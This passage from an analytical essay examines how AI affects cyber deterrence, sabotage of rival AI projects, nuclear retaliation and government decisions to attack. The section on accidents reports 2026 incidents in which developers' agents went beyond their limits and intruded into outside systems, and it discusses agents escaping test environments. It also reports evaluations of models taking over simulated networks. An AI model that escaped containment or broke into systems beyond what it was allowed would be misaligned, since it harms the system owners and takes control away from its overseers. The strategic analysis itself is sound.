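Secrecy also keeps information from officials within the same government. Green and Long report that many participants in classified war games are not cleared to know about the capabilities involved. One organiser called these capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they work. Officials who agreed on an escalation ladder with a rival might not know which steps their own side could carry out.

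Governments have other ways to discourage cyberattacks. Nye emphasises that they can respond with more than cyberattacks of their own, and the United States reserves the right to use economic or military means. Good defences work whether or not the attacker is known. An attacker may also hold back because the attack would hurt it too, which Nye calls entanglement. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan, but the central bank warned that this would hurt China too, and the government sided with the bank. Entanglement would protect a data centre reserved for research less well than a cloud service that the attacker's own companies use.

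### Identifying the attacker

Investigators may need months to trace a cyberattack, and their first impressions can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia when hackers stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase. Nye recounts that in 2015 the US Justice Department identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Nye nevertheless thinks governments can often attribute an attack well enough to deter. How much certainty they need depends on whom they have to convince. A government considering retaliation wants high confidence, but it can use spies and intercepted messages as well as traces in the network. The attacker knows what it did but can never be sure its role is still hidden. The public may want proof, but publishing it can make the source unusable. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the American government blamed North Korea without fully explaining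 how it knew, and many technical experts doubted it. Their doubts diminished after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed that access.

Sabotage meant as a warning may work best if the rival government knows who was responsible but its public does not, since public anger could force the government to retaliate. States sometimes leave clues deliberately while officially denying involvement. But a third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could plant similar clues.

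### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

In 2017 American intelligence and military leaders told Congress that adversaries with offensive cyber capabilities could be prone to preemptive attack and rapid escalation. Borghard and Lonergan ask why this has not happened. They cite a survey by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues of incidents between 2000 and 2014, in which rivals tended to respond only to minor cyberattacks, and usually with similar severity. Borghard and Lonergan found just two cases in which a state answered hacking with physical force. The United States used drones against Islamic State in 2015 and Israel bombed Hamas hackers in 2019, and neither target was a state that could escalate much in return.

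Borghard and Lonergan attribute this restraint to the limits of cyber tools. A government may have no suitable way into an important target when a crisis begins, and preparing one gives both sides time to calm down. An attack can also expose access that the government values for spying. The damage is usually temporary. A 2015 attack attributed to Russia cut power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost companies around the world about $10 billion, but no state treated it as an act of war. Reportedly, nobody had died as a direct result of a cyberattack by 2019.

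Borghard and Lonergan developed the argument in a book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023; Borghard now publishes under the name Lonergan). Lonergan's Foreign Affairs article, *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, adds that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, by other scholars, likewise concludes from decades of research that conflict in cyberspace does not typically lead to escalation.

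This evidence favours hacking over bombing as a way to stop an AI project, but much of it comes from attacks that mattered little to the balance of power. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) treats a crisis between the United States and China as the most likely setting for cyber capabilities to create new risks of escalation, if they create any. An attack meant to prevent a rival from dominating the world would be a much harder test of that evidence than a power cut lasting a few hours.

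Cyberattacks limited enough to be safe for the attacker do too little damage to be effective sabotage. An attack that crippled a project for a year would serve the attacker's purpose, but the victim might see it as no different from bombing. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* explains that whether a cyber operation counts as an armed attack depends on its consequences, not the instruments used. That standard allows a government to answer severe cyber sabotage with force.

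Borghard and Lonergan see the greatest danger when the stakes are high and a state wants to escalate but has no effective cyberattack available. The state may then turn to physical force.

### If only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a data centre that hackers cannot enter could be dangerous under MAIM, although it would seem to be good for stability. AI developers are likely to improve their security as the stakes rise, and they may be able to use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. Better surveillance could also keep out human saboteurs. If cyberattack and covert sabotage both became impractical, rivals could deter a bid for superintelligence only by threatening to fire missiles.

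Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a situation could easily escalate. If a developer began to hide its most advanced work, its rival might wrongly conclude that the work was in a particular data centre, attack it and risk nuclear war. This could happen even if security were not perfect everywhere, because a single country with weak hacking skills might see missiles as its only option, and so might a country that could get into a project's network but not do enough damage.

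Better security against cyberattacks can make a missile strike more likely. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival completed superintelligence. It would lose 5 by launching a cyberattack and 60 by firing missiles, mainly because of the war that might follow. The missiles would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. The government tries the cyberattack first. If that fails, its expected loss is 80 if it fires missiles and 100 if it does nothing, so it fires. If the cyberattack has a 70 per cent chance of working, the chance of a missile strike is therefore 30 per cent. If better security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 20 per cent, the chance of a missile strike rises to 80 per cent.

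If a missile strike instead meant a loss of 90 for the government, its total expected loss from firing would be 110, so it would accept its rival's success. Better security would still raise the chance that the project goes ahead from 30 to 80 per cent, but it would not lead to a missile strike. The argument therefore applies only to governments that would prefer a likely war to a rival's superintelligence. A developer deciding how well to protect its network cannot be sure whether it faces such a government.

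Better security could also give rivals more reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer that reached the top level would prevent rivals from sabotaging it or catching up by stealing its model weights. Its rivals would then expect a larger and more lasting shift in power, with fewer ways to stop it short of war.

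It is uncertain how much difference security would make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with advanced cyber capabilities seem to struggle to cause severe, targeted damage, and that few cyberattacks have had a great impact, even in wars. If hacking could not stop a major AI project today, rivals would already have to choose between missile strikes and restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds, since an AI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. They expect any deterrence to be temporary, because better methods and hardware will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary.

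### How well AI systems can attack networks

Cyberattack may also be the capability a government is trying to keep from its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing a "superweapon", such as AI that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, might tempt rivals to act before it was too late. In 2026 AI systems were still some way from demonstrating such a capability, but they were improving quickly.

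The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to a small corporate network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that a later version finished in six of ten. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be chance, but the later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before.

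The simulated networks are easier targets than most important real networks. Nobody defends them, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. If a defender had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of 32 steps, only about 19 per cent of otherwise flawless attacks would go undetected. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

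AISI also tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. The two leading models it tested in the spring exceeded both trends. The figures have wide margins of error because only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more. To keep results comparable, AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so the figures understate what the best models can do.

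OpenAI has since designated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules. The designation is a developer's judgement about its own product and comes with no success rate to compare with AISI's. A foreign government might take it as a serious warning or as partly a boast.

### An advantage that may not last

A government with a lead in AI hacking might be tempted to use it early, because the lead could soon disappear. One reason is that AI also helps defenders. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Suppose AI raised the monthly chance that defenders close a given way into a network from 10 to 30 per cent. The chance that it stays open for six months would fall from 53 to 12 per cent, so a government that saved it for a future crisis would probably find it closed.

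Borghard and Lonergan argue that fear of losing access does not generally make states rush to attack, because cyber operations have a "use it and lose it" quality, meaning that using a capability nearly guarantees losing it. But this is a reason for restraint only if a government that waits can expect to keep its access. If defenders are likely to cut off that access within weeks anyway, the government gains less by waiting.

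AI could also make lost access easier to replace. A government whose AI systems quickly found new weaknesses would lose less by using one, which might make it more willing to attack. It would also have less need to hurry, since it could expect to find another way in later. Replaceable access might even make cyber threats more effective deterrents, because the government could demonstrate one capability and keep others in reserve. That would meet one of Green and Long's conditions for revealing a secret. But finding weaknesses faster would also reduce the preparation time that Borghard and Lonergan believe gives leaders a chance to calm down.

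Competitors may also catch up soon. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, close to Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capabilities. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, open models can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can. A government might see this as a reason to use its advantage while it has one. It might also conclude that attacking a rival's project would achieve little if anyone will be able to download a model with the same capability within months.

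If cyberattack capabilities spread rapidly, defence would become more valuable than preventive attack, provided defenders act in time. Defenders who find a flaw must still fix it on every computer, and hospitals or power companies may take much longer to install updates than a leading AI developer.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In several incidents in 2026, developers' own agents went beyond their intended limits. These included the break-in at Hugging Face and incidents involving Australian and American government systems. An AI system can therefore carry out a serious intrusion without a government ordering it.

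AI agents that escape their test environment could create an attribution problem that earlier writers on cyber deterrence did not have to consider. In Nye's account, an attacking government knows what it has done. But if a company's agents escaped and entered a foreign network, the company might not know at first, and its government might know even less. The victim could correctly trace the intrusion to the company's computers but still be wrong about who was responsible, and the company's government would sincerely deny the accusation.

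The risk that a government would mistake such an accident for an attack by another state is inferred from the incidents, which show only that agents can break into outside systems. How a government would interpret an intrusion by a rival's agents probably depends on relations between the two countries at the time. Suppose that in any month there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival's AI agents accidentally enter a government's network, and that in peacetime there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the rival deliberately sends them. If an intrusion occurs, the chance that it was deliberate is about 20 per cent. If a crisis raises the monthly chance of a deliberate attack to 10 per cent, the same intrusion is about 83 per cent likely to be deliberate. During a crisis, officials could therefore see the start of a war in an accident that they would have settled by telephone in peacetime.

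An explanation might not help much, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, the company might have to share detailed records of what its agents did, which could reveal how capable its models are and how it trains them. Real accidents would also give governments a new excuse for deliberate attacks by AI agents, which they could blame on a faulty test.

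Proof that nobody intended an intrusion might not prevent retaliation. If governments judge a cyber operation by its consequences, as The Strategist describes, an accident that caused a deadly power failure could qualify as an armed attack. The victim might also decide that a rival unable to control its agents was as dangerous as a hostile one, and treat the accident as a reason to stop the rival's project.

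## Whether an AI lead could cancel nuclear retaliation

A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing a war on land. If a lead in AI could remove that ability, the leader's rivals would have much more to fear and would have to act before they lost it. If it could not, they could fall far behind in AI and still be very hard to conquer. In the earlier war model, nuclear forces that can survive an attack make the expected shift in power smaller and the cost of war, *c*, larger, so attacking a nuclear state's AI project becomes less attractive.

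Before nuclear weapons, a country with a much larger economy could usually build stronger forces and defeat a smaller one. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares those wars to wrestling matches. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks that even massive economic growth from AI would not let the leading country conquer such a state.

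### The case that AI could cancel retaliation

To escape retaliation, a government would have to destroy its rival's weapons first, stop launch orders from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make this possible. It might find every mobile launcher, expose submarines by creating a "transparent ocean", and produce a missile defence that eliminates the rival's ability to strike back. They also suggest it might produce weapons that nobody can yet foresee and a "fog of war machine" that would hide a country's intentions and capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. They do not estimate how likely any of these developments is.

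In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in more detail that cost, rather than physics, has kept nuclear powers from disarming one another. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design and engineering behind military hardware and cut its cost to a tenth. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, laser satellites to spot the submarines themselves as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. The radar satellites would also find mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken leaders' moral objections to launching one.

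Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would not be enough. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and defence becomes worthwhile when the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the rest on production and launches. If AI cut the cost of research, administration and sales to zero, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production and launches would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects greater savings on military hardware, where secrecy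 and paperwork add to the cost.

A leader with an explosively growing economy might be able to outspend its rivals anyway. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

### The case that retaliation would survive

Fearon doubts that AI could give any leader enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike. Thousands of things would have to go right, and no government could rehearse the attack against its real targets. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent likely to work, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that all of them worked. At 99.99 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent. A good plan could tolerate some failures, but without realistic tests the planners would struggle to tell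 whether each step was 99.9 or 99.99 per cent reliable.

The defender can also respond in many ways, such as building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and moving its forces at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes on their own territory. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by other means, such as smuggling. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

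Fearon adds that rivals would have time to react while factories and armed forces turned a new design into a working weapon.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, specialists in technology and national security, reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A navy can play recordings of a submarine to mislead listeners, and crews can hide mobile launchers under netting or bridges. A defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's to take these measures. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even if the same system cost a tenth as much, it would still be too small to stop Russia's.

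Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand that was designed to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, but mainly by gaining time for other attacks. An attacker could not test its code on the real network without seeming to start a war.

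Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a manuscript still forthcoming in February 2026, also thinks sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. Until Coates's argument is published, the conclusion adds little to the reasons Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani give.

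### When a strike is 98 per cent effective

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 98 per cent of them on average. Four would be expected to survive, enough to devastate several cities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low chance of a single weapon surviving could deter an attack. If each warhead's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is below 2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

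In practice, warheads are not independent. Those on the same submarine survive or sink together, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200. One flaw in the attacker's detection system could also save every submarine at once. The average is four in each of these cases:

| How failures are related | Chance that no warhead survives | Number that survive otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Each warhead survives or not independently | 2% | Usually one to eight |
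| Ten submarines carry 20 warheads each | 82% | Usually 20 |
| One flaw would save the whole arsenal | 98% | 200 |

In the first case, the attacker will almost certainly suffer some retaliation but is very unlikely to face more than ten warheads. In the last case, it will probably escape retaliation altogether but has a one-in-fifty chance of facing the entire arsenal. A reckless leader might find the last gamble more tempting, even though it risks a far worse outcome.

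Missile defence helps most in the first case. If it stopped 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from 2 to 67 per cent. In the last case, if the flaw occurred, about 20 warheads would still get through, or more if such a large attack overwhelmed the defence. An attacker that does not know how its failures are related cannot tell which case applies.

A defender is also in danger when its weapons share a vulnerability. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so one breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose its whole force. The United States also has bombers and missiles in silos, which the same breakthrough would not affect.

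Strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal hardly matters, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

A state with an AI lead might strike sooner in a crisis if it thought it could limit the damage from retaliation. In the earlier example with vulnerable forces, striking first is the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 33 per cent. If AI cut the loss from striking first from 20 to 5, that threshold would fall to 11 per cent. Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause a first strike than a calm decision to disarm a rival.

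### Would past limits bind a superintelligence?

Fearon reasons from what engineers and armed forces can do now, so one objection is that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he argues, no policy would protect anyone, and no country could trust even its own leaders with it. He therefore looks for things that no AI could do, such as predicting a coin toss that a general makes in private. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that no computer could combine all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

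Even with these limits, an AI lead might still cancel retaliation. If sensors could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean, choosing a course at random would not hide one. Testing may also be less of an obstacle than Fearon suggests. A navy could not rehearse the strike, but it could spend months in peacetime tracking a rival's submarines and check its estimates when they returned to port. It still could not learn how well it would tell submarines from decoys that the rival was saving for a war. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear war would then be among the worst problems.

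The lag between invention and deployment also slows the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that changes to strategic forces generally take a very long time, so a country might not keep up with a rival whose research had sped up. The paper suggests that the country could probably preserve its ability to retaliate by innovating constantly, at the risk of an arms race.

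A leader that had to fill the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors in orbit would need time, and others would see the work. But if better software could find submarines and launchers in data the leader already collects, the leader might gain this ability quickly and without others noticing. Winter-Levy accepts that rapid progress of this kind could temporarily leave a rival vulnerable without its knowledge. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger against the large construction projects that Pimpale describes than against a sudden advance in software. Even with such an advance, the leader would risk its cities by relying on an untested system.

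### Could a leader dominate without attacking?

Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never used nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that technical superiority leads so directly to political control. The United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has little power to make North Korea give up things that North Korea cares about.

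These cases are good evidence that a weaker state can refuse demands that threaten its survival. They are weaker evidence that it can refuse smaller demands, because a threat of nuclear war over a lost export market would be hard to believe. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear power. A state with an AI lead might gain a great deal through steps that were each too small to justify nuclear retaliation, and it might also use propaganda to weaken a rival from within. Fearon expects AI to make people more distrustful and divided, but he thinks near-total control of public opinion is fanciful.

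Nuclear weapons also do little to protect a country from a rival's AI that has escaped its owner's control. A government that mainly fears such an accident would have a reason to attack the rival's AI project even if it were sure its own nuclear forces would survive.

### What governments may do if they believe it

Governments that fear for their nuclear forces may take dangerous steps to protect them, even before anyone has built a system able to disarm a rival. A LawAI commentary predicts that countries will adopt high-risk strategies if AGI threatens their ability to retaliate. They might prepare to launch on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands, or let junior commanders decide whether to launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. Horowitz (2026)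 likewise expects nuclear states to use AI in more dangerous ways if they are less confident that they could retaliate.

Beliefs can also restrain governments. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI developed by a private company. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but find it much harder to imagine life under a rival with AGI.

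But a false belief could also lead to an attack, as Mueller warns. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's AI project now, while its own weapons still discourage the worst retaliation. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's model, a one-in-five chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could be enough to justify an attack. A government that believed the chance was that high might attack even if no AI could ever find all its submarines and the true chance were therefore zero.

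## Who becomes a target and who would decide to attack

Deterrence theory usually assumes that a government controls the dangerous project and can retaliate if someone attacks it. But companies own the leading AI projects in both the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). These companies have no armies, so if one were attacked, a government would have to decide how to respond to an attack on something it does not own.

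### What a company can do if a state attacks it

A company can restore saved models, repair its buildings and improve its security, but it cannot lawfully counterattack. International law gives the right of self-defence to states, and American law forbids companies from breaking into an attacker's computers, even after an attack. A company can therefore practise deterrence by denial, but only its government can threaten punishment.

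Suppose a rival would gain 20 by delaying a country's AI project and lose 100 if that country retaliated. The attack is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 20 per cent. The rival might put that chance at 90 per cent for a military laboratory, 40 per cent for a company's data centre at home and 10 per cent for one the company rents abroad. Only the last would be worth attacking, even if all three were doing the same work.

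A company's aims may also differ from its government's. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among companies and one between superpowers. A company might rush to deploy a model to beat a domestic competitor, and a foreign government might mistake this for a national decision to race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures, over four years and report that the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests was a recurring pattern.

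This also makes reassurance harder. A chief executive can promise that a system will never serve as a weapon, but the government might later buy it, requisition it or take over the company. Even a rival that believes the executive is sincere has to consider whether the company will be free to keep the promise.

### When a company looks like part of the state

AlphaGo, a program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Chinese military authors discussed what it meant for war, and Xiao's study of their writing illustrates how a company can come to look like an arm of a foreign state. Such writing is evidence of how some officers think, but it does not establish what China's leaders would do about an American company.

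Americans often see Chinese companies in the same way. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Beijing as erasing the line between the state, the armed forces and companies. If each government believes this about the other, neither will be much reassured to learn that a project is private.

Military customers give the belief some basis. Iran justified its March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres partly by saying that they supported its enemy's forces, and Defense.info reports that the Revolutionary Guards also listed Microsoft and Google sites as targets. Defense.info argues that once a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity, keeping commercial and military work together becomes a liability. Separating the two would weaken one argument for attacking a company's commercial sites, but it would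 not reassure a government that feared AGI itself.

Governments trying to protect data centres may make them look more like military targets. In an opinion article quoted by Fortune (2026), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, called data "a strategic asset" because the Pentagon needs it to connect aircraft, missiles and satellites. If officials adopted this language, an attacker might expect stronger retaliation but also feel more entitled to attack. Deptula no longer speaks for the armed forces, so his article does not commit the American government to this position.

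### Would the government respond as if the country had been attacked?

Past American statements don't settle how a president would judge a cyberattack that crippled a leading AI company. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, President Obama called it "cyber-vandalism" rather than an act of war, and the government responded with sanctions on North Korea. But the 2018 nuclear posture review left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack on a leading AI company would probably matter more than the one on Sony, but it might kill nobody and leave the power and water running.

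Iran's strikes on Amazon do not settle the question either, because the United States was already at war with Iran. Its later military action cannot show what it would have done if the conflict had begun with an attack on a company.

A missile attack on an American company's data centre in the Gulf would also violate the host country's territory, and the host might want a quick settlement when Washington wanted retaliation, or the reverse. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that decisions about where to build data centres have become strategic as well as commercial. It recommends asking which equipment and kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. A company that runs only customer services abroad exposes less of its research to an attack that its own government might not retaliate for.

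A government could try to remove the doubt by promising to treat an attack on any frontier developer as an attack on the country. Companies might then take less care over their own security or build in riskier places, because the government would bear some of the consequences of an attack. A vaguer promise would reduce this problem but also deter attackers less.

### Acting against its own developers

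A foreign threat to sabotage an American project may be meant to make Washington stop the project, but this works only if Washington is able to stop it. Delaney's three-step account of MAIM ends with the United States backing down. If companies own the project, the president would have to persuade or compel them to stop, perhaps against their shareholders' wishes and in the face of lawsuits. China's leaders might mistake a slow legal process for defiance and attack.

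The government may also learn about a breakthrough late. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a subcommittee of the US Senate to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each among the best 1 per cent in the field. Mitre, who works at RAND, thought this could seriously upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. If the announcement were public, foreign governments would hear it on the same day as most of the US government. Rivals would be choosing their response to the United States while the president was deciding what to do with the company.

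Taking over an AI company to slow its work could make things worse, because a rival abroad might mistake the takeover for the start of a crash programme. Whether the government wanted to slow the work or speed it up, it would at first do much the same things: post guards, restrict visitors and stop staff from publishing. To avoid being misread, it would have to explain its purpose and let the rival check it, at a time when it had the most reason for secrecy.

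A government worried mainly about losing control of AI has a further reason to act at home, because stopping its own most dangerous project carries no risk of nuclear retaliation and needs no foreign intelligence. But stopping it means giving up a lead, which few governments would do unless they expected rivals to hold back too.

### How officials reason in RAND's exercises

Nobody can observe a real decision to attack an AGI project, so researchers ask officials and experts to act one out. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest publicly described effort of this kind. Rich Girven reported for RAND in late 2025 that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played nine scenarios in a total of 52 runs. Each run lasts two hours, and the players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 people per run.

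*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants play senior American officials in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, and must recommend a course of action to the president. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

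Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in describing its model as AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage.

Participants' beliefs about a first-mover advantage shaped how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but endanger stability with China. Those who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants also disagreed about the main danger. Those who worried more about falling behind favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

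Much of the discussion concerned milder measures. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Access to such data would help a company but would also give a foreign government better grounds for treating the company as part of the state.

These results agree with Burdette and Demelash's theory that beliefs about the shift in power drive the pressure to attack. They also add a point the theory leaves out, that the officials most convinced of the danger are the most willing to skip the usual procedures that might catch a mistake. Those procedures bring in lawyers, intelligence analysts and diplomats, any of whom might notice that the company's claim was exaggerated or that the Chinese programme was years from success.

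The exercises are much weaker evidence of how often governments would attack. If none of six groups had recommended an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the groups were a random sample of real governments. Ten runs without such a recommendation would lower that limit only to 26 per cent. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises, with 119 participants, on another scenario, a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

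More runs would not fix the other limitations. In Two Moonshots, the organisers chose what the intelligence agencies reported, including a budget and a 12-month deadline. A real president might get a far less clear warning. Participants gave advice but did not have to face the consequences of a war. The exercise also examined American decisions, so it cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond to them. Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what two-hour games can achieve.

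### An American proposal to plan for intervention

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise of this kind with the narrower purpose of testing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

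Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Although the United States leads in frontier models, he thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead. The country behind, which he calls the "laggard state", would then have several options.

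| Option | What it would involve | Main difficulty or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Persuading China to stop or accept limits | China may refuse |
| Espionage | Stealing or reverse engineering the technology | The United States has not organised its spies for this in decades |
| Sabotage | Infiltrating a site or launching a cyberattack | China may retaliate, though perhaps not on a large scale |
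| Physical attack | Destroying data centres with missiles and bombs | General war |

According to the Bulgarian outlet Dir.bg, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already tolerate them to some extent as short of war. That tolerance might not extend to an attack that deprived China of AGI.

Stokes describes physical attack as the most dangerous option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The option includes preventive strikes before China has AGI. American agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of general war. He acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

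Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, made this sound like a call to bomb China. The formal recommendation is to hold an exercise, and at an event in September Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Planning for an attack is different from recommending one, but it can still alarm the target country, and a plan that already exists is easier to use in a crisis.

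Two of Stokes's own arguments weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, since a country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might not be feasible. In the model based on Patell and Guest, doubt about the rival's eventual advantage means that aggression must be more likely before an attack is justified. He also warns that the four phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A president might then bomb a project that was not close to AGI, or one that had already succeeded.

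William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness". Dir.bg objects that the paper lacks a thorough analysis of how China would respond. TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. According to Stokes, the United States leads today, so China is the laggard and every option in the table is already open to it.

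### How Chinese media responded

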